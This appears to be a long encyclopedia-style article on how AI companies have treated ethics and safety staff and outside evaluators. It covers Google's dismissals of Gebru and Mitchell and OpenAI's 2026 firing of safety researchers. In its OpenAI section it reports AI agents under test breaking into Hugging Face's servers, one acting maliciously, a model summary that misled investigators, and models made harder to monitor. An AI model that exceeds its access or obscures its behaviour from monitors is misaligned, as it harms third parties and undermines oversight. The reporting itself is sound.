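# Industry hostility toward AI ethics and safety staff, and the relationship between corporate practitioners and outside critics

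## Ethics staff, safety staff and their outside critics

AI companies employ people to look for the harm their products might do. Since 2020, some of these employees have lost their jobs or resigned in protest, and several companies have closed or merged their teams. Many say that managers punished them for objections that stood in the way of a product. The companies answer that these people broke rules, or that the work continues elsewhere in the company. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired three safety researchers. The company cited a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. One of the three wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Such disputes reflect an older argument about whether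 a company's employees can restrain it at all, or whether that takes outside critics.

### Two groups of employees

Ethics staff, also called responsible AI staff, try to find and reduce the harms of AI products, such as bias, loss of privacy and misuse. Most of their jobs date from a series of public scandals. In *'It's an especially bad time'*, a 2023 CNN report, Duffy traces the hiring to the aftermath of the 2016 US presidential election, when online platforms came under scrutiny and took on specialists in election safety, misinformation and extremism. Some also formed ethical AI teams. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) point to other crises, over racial bias in the error rates of facial recognition and of software that scores defendants before trial, and over tools for the battlefield and immigration enforcement. They call the new employees "ethics owners" because, in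 corporate language, a person who "owns" an issue is responsible for it across divisions. Nearly all the ethics owners they interviewed named outside pressure as a main reason their job existed.

Pressure also came from inside the companies. Google's Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked the researcher Margaret Mitchell to become their manager. In Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, team member Alex Hanna said that the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, and that Google had not been "feeling particularly magnanimous". Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, Salesforce and Sony also had such teams, according to VentureBeat.

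Safety staff work on whether advanced AI systems behave as intended and stay under human oversight. Their jobs date back to the founding of laboratories whose creators already thought the technology might be dangerous. In an early mission statement, OpenAI, which began in 2015, promised openness but said it expected to create, in time, "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling systems more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, as TNW recounts.

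Few people work on AI safety. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Any such count depends on who is included. News reports on "safety teams" often include trust and safety staff, who moderate what users post. Duffy's account of layoffs at the streaming platform Twitch, for example, covers them together with responsible AI workers.

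### Advice, review and testing

Ethics staff often work between the legal department and the product teams. They sit on or run review boards and write procedures meant to keep products in line with the company's published principles, as Data & Society's *Too Big a Word* describes. Safety staff test models before release, assess risks and do research. Neither group usually has a veto. One senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that product teams will skip a review they see as a pointless roadblock "because they don't have to". TNW reported that when OpenAI merged its safety organisation into its research division in 2026, the company promised a "more direct role" in launch decisions, which is less than a veto.

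Much of the later conflict involves ethics and safety employees who lack the power to block a product, and this weakness helps explain it. They can try to persuade colleagues whose reviews and bonuses depend on launches, revenue and clicks. If that fails, they can only publish or talk to someone outside the company, and both can conflict with company rules on sharing information.

### Critics and evaluators outside

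An outside critic is an academic, journalist, campaigner or former employee who publicly judges a company without being paid by it. Critics can speak freely but have little access to internal information. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A critic without internal evidence on such a question is partly guessing.

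Ethics and safety staff have evidence of problems but need pressure from outside critics to get companies to act on it. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies tend not to deal with biases their own researchers have found until someone publicly challenges the product. The pressure can also backfire. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Duffy that chief executives who hire such teams and are still criticised may start to ask, "is this worth the investment?"

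Critics and ethics staff also use the word "ethics" differently. Data & Society distinguishes four meanings: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. Critics mostly mean moral justice, while ethics staff work mostly on the other three and are least equipped to consider whether the business model itself is just. A critic may therefore see a careful product review as ethics washing, the use of ethics teams or principles to look responsible without changing anything. Data & Society thinks critics probably can't achieve their larger goals unless someone inside the company does this procedural work.

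Outside evaluators occupy a position between company staff and outside critics. They are independent organisations that a company lets test its models or examine an incident, and in exchange for access they accept some limits on what they can say. The best known is METR, a nonprofit. Its confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, and at the most restricted end staff refer to unreleased models only by codename (METR, 2026). In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made.

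Some of the restraint comes from the evaluators themselves. METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with companies affected the process behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

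In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun "employee-like access" and listed independence among its criteria, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. A month earlier, when Anthropic had committed to the plan but not yet announced that the access had begun, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objected that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The second objection is harder to answer, because it would still apply if evaluators without such ties replaced METR.

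OpenAI's version, which began in November 2026, looks narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four participating organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

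### Degrees of hostility

Hostility toward ethics and safety staff ranges from neglect to open attack. Neglect means a company keeps a team but denies it resources or ignores its reports. Google promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics team. A year later, it declined to give Tech Brew (2022) figures on headcount or funding, and Hanna, who had left by then, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened".

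Managers go further when they exclude the staff from decisions, either by no longer consulting them or by taking over the choice of what they may publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research was fit to publish. Closing a team is the next step, though everyone on it may keep a job at the company. When OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026, it moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

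Dismissal is more severe, and the parties may disagree about whether it happened. The researcher Timnit Gebru says that Google fired her in 2020, while Fortune (2021) reported that Google has insisted she resigned. The most severe acts are lawsuits, subpoenas and public campaigns to discredit a person, which can target outside critics as well as employees. This order reflects how badly each act affects the people concerned. The danger to the public may follow a different order, because years of neglect may let through more bad products than one firing.

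Executives who hear an objection, answer it with reasons and launch anyway are not being hostile, provided the objector keeps the job, the budget and the standing to object again. Layoffs are not always hostile either. If a company cuts a tenth of its workforce and a tenth of its ethics staff, the ethics cut needs no special explanation, but the loss of a whole team does. Even then, it can be hard to know what to compare the loss with. Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team in 2023 and told CNN that "hundreds of people" still worked on these issues, some of them in newer teams. If so, the company lost one team and kept most of the function, but readers cannot tell from the statement what those people do.

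### Four explanations for a harsh act

Outsiders can usually establish that a firing or closure took place, but the motive is harder to determine. Four explanations recur, and each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of a costly objection | The act soon follows an objection that threatened a launch, revenue or reputation; the stated reasons are vague or change | Colleagues who objected just as strongly keep their posts and influence |
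| Protection of confidential information | A rule older than the dispute, a specific disclosure that broke it, and equal treatment of leakers who had no safety complaint | The information was already public, or sharing it was part of the job |
| Cost-cutting or duplication | Cuts across many departments; transfers; another team that visibly takes over the work | The company is hiring fast elsewhere and nobody picks up the work |
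| Personal conduct | A complaint from a colleague that predates the objection, and similar penalties for similar conduct | The complaint surfaces only after the objection |

Suppressing concerns and enforcing confidentiality are the hardest pair to tell apart, because an employee who takes a safety concern outside the company nearly always discloses company information too. OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can enforce a genuine rule strictly against people it finds troublesome and leniently against everyone else.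 Only a comparison with its treatment of other rule-breakers would show this.

When a company is said to have closed a team, it can be hard to establish even what happened. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team among existing teams, in what the company called streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for each risk area reported to its head of safety.

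Team cuts can also be explained without malice or thrift. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams* suggests that ethics researchers often advise developers to "stop and reflect", whereas software companies organize work into bugs and tickets, which are specific tasks that someone can finish. On this theory, the teams were cut because engineers could not act on their advice. That may hold in some places, but it fits Microsoft poorly, because former members of its Ethics and Society team said their job was to translate the company's principles for the people building products.

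Claims about personal conduct are the hardest to check. In February 2026 KFGO relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Employers have privacy and legal reasons to keep personnel files closed, so a company's silence about the details is not evidence for either side. More than one explanation can also be true, since managers can use a real budget cut to remove a team they already found tiresome.

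### At-will employment and pay in shares

Most American technology employees work at will, which means that either side may end the job at any time, and the employer may do so for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee who alleges retaliation generally has to provide evidence that they were punished for raising a concern. These two rules affect nearly every case, and they allow companies to say very little about a firing, as companies often do.

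The other feature is that AI companies give much of an employee's pay as shares or share units, earned in stages over several years. Someone who leaves or loses the job early usually forfeits the part not yet earned. Even vested equity, the part already earned, can be hard to sell while a company is private, because the holder may need the company's permission. Exit agreements can add further conditions. Employees who risk their jobs by objecting therefore have more to lose as the company's value rises. Smaller sums matter too. One former Twitch employee would speak to Duffy only anonymously, for fear of losing severance pay.

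### Which cases become public

The cases that reach the news make companies look more hostile than they are, because there is normally nothing to report when an employee persuades a company to drop a harmful feature. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch.

Quiet departures distort the picture in the other direction. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people "loud quitting" from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within one week that February, including an Anthropic safety researcher who posted a two-page letter with footnotes, but most people who leave a job write no such letter. When Kokotajlo was asked in 2024 why a series of OpenAI safety researchers had resigned, he could not explain every case, although they had been his colleagues. Some had perhaps given up in frustration, and others may have found better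 work. Outside evaluation has the same gap, since METR's pilot let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information.

Nobody knows which of the two distortions is larger, so counting public cases cannot establish the rate of retaliation. A well-documented case can still show how a company removed someone, what reasons it gave, and whether the record supported those reasons.

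## Google and its ethics researchers, 2018 to 2021

The best-documented early case occurred at Google, which parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, within three months of each other. People on both sides immediately wrote down their accounts, and several of their emails became public. The departures followed almost three years of staff protests, which had shown employees that protesting could work and given managers reason to fear that any dispute would spread.

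### Protests and a nine-day council

In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage. They asked Pichai to cancel Google's part in it and to promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints the letter along with Google's earlier assurance that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

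Academics backed the employees in their own open letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. Simonite's Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) reports that Gebru, then at Microsoft, joined more than 1,000 other researchers in urging Google to withdraw. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published seven AI principles, which ruled out work on weapons and surveillance but left room for other defence work.

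In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, after a New York Times report revealed a $90 million exit payment to an accused executive. Timnit Gebru, who had joined Google two months earlier, also walked out.

In March 2019, Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* named eight outside experts to a council that would meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition. Time reported that hundreds of employees petitioned to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on gay and transgender people. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew because the council was not "the right forum" for him, according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.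 Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

Opinions differ on how much was lost when the council closed. Bryson (2019), a computer scientist who sat on it, valued its members because they knew things Google did not and were likely to say exactly what they thought. According to VentureBeat, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper had argued that a board that met four times a year could not evaluate Google's AI work or even get a clear picture of it. If she was right, the public lost very little oversight.

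Later that month two organisers of the walkout accused Google of retaliation in an internal letter, which Kowitt (2019) obtained and described in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*. Meredith Whittaker worked on AI ethics at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, an outside research body. She wrote that after the council closed, she learned she could stay only if she gave up her AI ethics work, including her work at the institute. Claire Stapleton, who worked in marketing at YouTube, wrote that two months after the walkout she heard she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to her. By her account, Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after her lawyer contacted the company.

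Google replied that it regularly reorganises teams and that "there has been no retaliation here". The letter is the women's own testimony, and ten colleagues co-signed it. If Stapleton described the reversal correctly, a routine reorganisation is a poor explanation, because a company would have little reason to undo one after a lawyer called. Whittaker left Google later in 2019.

### The paper on language models

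Gebru and Mitchell's team of about a dozen people sometimes persuaded Google to give up potential revenue. With the team's help, Google launched a face-recognition service that identified only public figures and sold it only to vetted media customers, which left other business to Microsoft and Amazon. Gebru and Mitchell also fought their managers over how Google treated women. In 2019 they and two colleagues circulated a document complaining that senior managers dismissed remarks about inequality as "temper tantrums".

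Simonite found that 40 Google employees met in September 2020 to discuss the future of large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text. Google already used one of its own, BERT, in its search engine. Two other responsible AI teams attended the meeting, but nobody had invited Gebru's. That month, Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began writing a paper about the risks of such models.

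The draft covered four risks, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises. The first was the environmental harm from training models. An earlier study had estimated that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five average American cars over their lifetimes. An ordinary training run for BERT emitted roughly as much as one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco. Gebru and her co-authors objected mainly that rich organisations get most of the benefit while climate change hits poor communities hardest.

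The second risk was the training text. It is scraped from the internet, so it contains abuse and prejudice and over-represents countries where more people are online. It is also too large for anyone to check. The published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), called this "documentation debt" and recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can document. The third risk was that profitable language models would draw effort away from research into systems that might understand language or learn from less data. The fourth was that readers take fluent text to be meaningful. The paper cited the case of a Palestinian man whom police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

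The paper surveyed published studies, contained no new experiments and did not rely on company secrets. It mentioned Google's BERT more than a dozen times but also discussed OpenAI's GPT-3. An academic who read the submitted version told Simonite that it was "middle of the road".

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". His email, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, gave as examples newer work that made large models much more efficient and recent methods for reducing bias. Dean also complained that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google requires two weeks for review. The written criticisms that managers passed to Gebru were vaguer. According to her recollection and notes, they were that the paper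 treated its topics "casually", painted too bleak a picture, and overlooked that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls it described.

Dean's complaint about missing research may have had some merit. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure bias but called them insufficient, and Bender said she was open to adding to its 128 references. But authors normally respond to complaints about citations by revising their papers, and Dean himself wrote that papers often need changes during review. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

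Dean acknowledged in his email that someone at Google approved the paper for submission before Google's reviewers had finished, which weakens the complaint about the deadline. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began writing, and had then waited two months for their comments. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

### From the order to the exit

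On 19 November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it, and gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru asked who had objected and what she could change. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. Gebru answered the next day with six pages of responses and a request for "further conversation rather than just further orders", as she told MIT Technology Review (2020). On 30 November Kacholia wrote back asking only for confirmation that Gebru had complied.

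Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In the first, she told Kacholia that she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave after taking time to settle her team. She sent the second to an internal list for women at Google's main AI laboratory and their allies. She accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody held leaders accountable for the results. She suggested finding ways to apply pressure from outside.

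Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google could not agree to the conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", she wrote, adding that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru, who was travelling, first heard the news from one of her staff. She announced that Google had fired her. The next day Dean told employees, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

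Both sides agree on the outline of Gebru's offer, so they mostly dispute whether she resigned or was fired. Google can point out that she had threatened to leave and that it was free to refuse her terms. But she had proposed to leave later, on a date still to be settled, as Kacholia acknowledged. "Fired" is the better description because Google chose the date, cut off her account, and gave a disciplinary reason that it would not have needed to accept a resignation.

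### Protest, resignations and reforms

Within two days of the announcement, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest, which called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". By 15 December the totals had passed 2,600 and 4,300. Fortune (2020) reported that on 16 December the Ethical AI team sent Pichai its own letter, asking that Google offer Gebru a more senior job and that Dean and Kacholia apologise to her. The researchers also wanted a public commitment to academic integrity, and insisted that they must be able to contest the company's "immediate revenue agendas" in their work. Nine Democrats in Congress also wrote to Pichai.

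As far as the public record shows, few signers left. David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at the company, resigned publicly over Gebru's treatment. Bengio, who had worked on AI at Google for 14 years, later quit to join Apple. Some outside academics turned down Google's money.

In February 2021, Google announced that Marian Croak, a senior Black engineering executive, would lead its scattered responsible AI teams, including the one Gebru had led. The next day, Dean closed the internal inquiry into Gebru's exit. He apologised that Google had not handled it "with more sensitivity" but did not withdraw the decision. According to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Pichai wrote that Google would start to grade executives on workforce diversity goals. Dean also promised a clearer procedure for approving papers, NDTV reported. In practice,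 this meant that lawyers and product teams were more involved when a subject was sensitive.

The diversity measures addressed one of Gebru's complaints, that leaders faced no consequences for poor results. Her other complaint was that people she could not identify had blocked her research. Google promised clearer rules in response, but its reforms also gave the business side a larger say.

The paper appeared in March 2021 without any Google affiliation. It lists four authors, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credits Mitchell and three other collaborators whose names are missing from the published version. Google therefore got what Kacholia had first asked for, but it also took what Dean later described as a "reputational hit".

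### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell stayed at Google after Gebru left and criticised the company in public. She pinned a document on Twitter arguing that racism and sexism lay behind the firing. She also wrote a script to search her corporate email for notes she had kept about alleged discrimination. Google's security software detected the activity, and the company locked her account in January 2021.

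Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, the same day that Dean and Pichai announced their reforms. The company said an investigation had found several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including moving "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" out of its systems. Mitchell's lawyers replied that Google had dismissed her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". When Google suspended her, the Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had said it was concerned about retaliation.

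Google and Mitchell's side agree that she ran an automated search of company email. Her side describes the material as her own notes on discrimination, while Google describes it as sensitive business documents and other people's data. Both descriptions could be partly true, because notes about how managers treated colleagues would very likely contain those colleagues' private information.

### The fired organisers

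Google had cited misuse of internal data before. In late 2019 it fired five employees who had organised against its hiring of a consultancy known for anti-union work or against its business with US Customs and Border Protection. They were engineers and activists, not ethics staff, but their case is relevant because a government agency examined Google's explanation.

On 2 December 2020, the day Google ended Gebru's employment, the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally spying on workers and firing two of them, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, Fortune (2020) reported. Berland had looked at colleagues' calendars, which any employee could open, and later testified that he wanted to know what part the consultants were playing in censoring internal criticism. Spiers had created a pop-up message reminding colleagues of their right to organise. Google said both had abused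 their access to internal systems.

The agency at first dismissed charges from other fired employees because its general counsel did not regard protesting against border-patrol contracts as protected activity under labour law (Common Dreams, 2020). It later added three more workers to the case. The initial dismissal matters for ethics staff because American labour law protects complaints about working conditions, but it is much less certain to protect objections to what a company sells.

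The case never produced a verdict. Agency records show that Berland reached a private settlement in July 2021 (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*). During the trial of the remaining claims, Google refused to hand over internal documents, including some about a project to discourage unionisation, and a judge ruled against it. In March 2022 Google settled with six more engineers on undisclosed terms (O'Brien, 2022, *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*). The NLRB's docket, *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer* (2019), marks the case as closed and lists procedural orders but no decision on the merits. Headlines such as KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize* therefore describe the agency's allegations rather than a judge's findings.

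Google also faced a complaint of retaliation from the right. In September 2019 it settled with the National Labor Relations Board over claims that it stifled dissent, and one of the complainants said that Google had fired him for being an outspoken conservative, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Google agreed to post a notice of employees' rights. This suggests that some of the conflict was about open dissent on any subject.

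### Which explanations survive

Cost-cutting almost certainly does not explain Gebru's dismissal. Google never mentioned savings, and said it would expand its responsible AI teams. A leak of confidential information is only slightly more plausible, since Dean's email did not accuse her of disclosing anything. Google told Simonite that managers had held back their feedback partly because they feared she would circulate it inside the company, but that fear does not explain why Google dismissed her.

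Gebru's personal conduct is harder to set aside as an explanation for her departure. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and some colleagues avoided subjects that might draw them into an argument with her. These tensions predate the paper. Gebru herself recalled that, before she became a manager, Bengio had to tell her that others were asking whether she knew she could be fired. But Dean had given her a glowing annual review in October, and the only conduct Kacholia cited was an email protesting against Google's treatment of women and minorities. Google's response doesn't show whether it objected to the email's tone or its content.

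The evidence best supports the view that Google suppressed an objection that could cost it money, though in a narrower form than critics usually claim. Gebru lost her job within a day of contesting an order and criticising the company to colleagues, and Kacholia's reply refers to both. It is less certain that Google blocked the paper to protect its language-model business. One employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Google also kept the reviewers' identities hidden and ordered the paper withdrawn before discussing edits, which fits that view. But Dean had known about the paper since October and said he would learn from reading it, and its Google co-authors did not lose their jobs when Gebru did. Some employees suspected a turf war with other responsible AI teams that had closer ties to products. Simonite could not establish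 who decided to stop the paper, so the motive remains unsettled.

Google's stated reason is much stronger in Mitchell's case. The company named a specific act, which its software had detected, and Mitchell did not deny running the search. The documents do not show how Google treated similar acts by employees who were not in conflict with it. It had enforced its data rules strictly against the organisers, but they were in conflict with management too. Retaliation remains possible, because Mitchell was searching for evidence against Google when it caught her and had been publicly attacking its conduct for weeks. The documents do not rule out either explanation, and both may be true. Google did not cite cost-cutting, and the data breach was the only misconduct it named.

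### Google in 2025 and 2026

Google declined in 2022 to give the headcount or budget of the group that Croak took over, so the group's later standing is hard to judge. The principles that came out of the Maven protest included promises not to design or deploy AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed those promises on 4 February 2025, according to TechRadar. In April 2026 about 600 employees, some of them from its AI laboratory DeepMind, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). They warned of "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation, much as the Maven signers had eight years earlier, but could no longer cite a company pledge against building weapons.

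## OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers who worked with outsiders

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. There is much less public evidence about the firings than about Gebru's dispute with Google, which left emails and a paper that anyone could read. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and one of the researchers says the company gave him its reason only orally. Two of the three regularly dealt with people outside the company as part of their jobs, so the dispute is largely about what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

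### METR's investigation and its limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared in late August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research had spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. They wrote that, apart from the cases they marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

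Limits on access restricted METR's investigation more than redaction restricted what it could publish. Readers on the forum LessWrong examined the terms of access in detail when discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice when the data was insufficient. The team could not run the model mainly responsible for the break-in, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

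METR also relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although a version of that model had played a minor part in the incident. METR found one of the model's summaries "substantially misleading" because it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. One reader complained that METR could answer only seven agreed questions, none about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Another argued that METR's future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, which is similar to Gyges's objection to METR's work at Anthropic.

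Politicians wanted more than METR could give them. On 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, told OpenAI that its answer to an earlier letter was "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he had asked for. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for a separate government investigation.

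Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the most detailed questions about the audit. In a letter of 9 September to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week. He asked why the period was so short, whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether they had seen the full logs for the whole operation. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He wanted answers by 24 September, and argued for his bill to make independent audits compulsory.

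Blumenthal also objected that OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, while acknowledging that it was "less monitorable". His footnote cites a post on X by Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI employee. About three weeks later, Korbak lost his job. No public evidence connects the post with the dismissal, but Korbak was already publicly associated with a subject that was awkward for the company.

### Three researchers and the reasons they report

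The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement that day, reprinted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". By the next morning, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

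Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic. He studied chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He had investigated why monitorability dropped in Astra-class models, and he was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. By his account, the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

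Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. She said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for opening an executive's email, a reason that involved neither outsiders nor a safety objection. But Wang suggested that there was more to her dismissal. Forlini reported that she wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

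Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and helped with the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Balesni publicly blamed the firings on OpenAI's corporate interests, though this is his own view of the motive.

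### The letter of 8 October

A week after the news broke, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they wanted to defend a culture in which staff could disagree openly and draw on outside experts. They worried that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to do either.

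The researchers flatly denied being the source for an article in The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said they did not know who the source was, and pointed out that the article had undermined their own work on limits for such designs. They also denied telling the press about their dismissals. They had heard rumours of an accusation involving a memo to the board, but said OpenAI never put it to them.

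Wang's account of the email is specific enough for the company to check. She says an executive had given her access to an inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not, and she could not remove it herself. Messages from that inbox appeared alongside those from her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

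The wording is softer on contact with outsiders. The three do not "believe" that they exceeded their job mandates. Korbak "made every effort" to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, checked in with his managers and understood that senior people supported the work. These claims of good faith leave open the possibility that one of the men disclosed something that a strict reading of the rules forbade, and they confirm that Balesni shared documents.

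The letter ends with three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the firings as a reason to drop METR or narrow its access.
- It should not go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor for as long as it relies on monitoring for safety.
- It should reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

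### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust", Chan reported. It told Fortune there had been a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. According to Forlini, it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, although Korbak says OpenAI gave him METR as the reason.

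OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so the public cannot tell what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, which rule applied, or when OpenAI adopted that rule. OpenAI also has not said whether it accuses all three of similar conduct. This does not prove a bad motive, but it means the public cannot check OpenAI's use of the word "clear."

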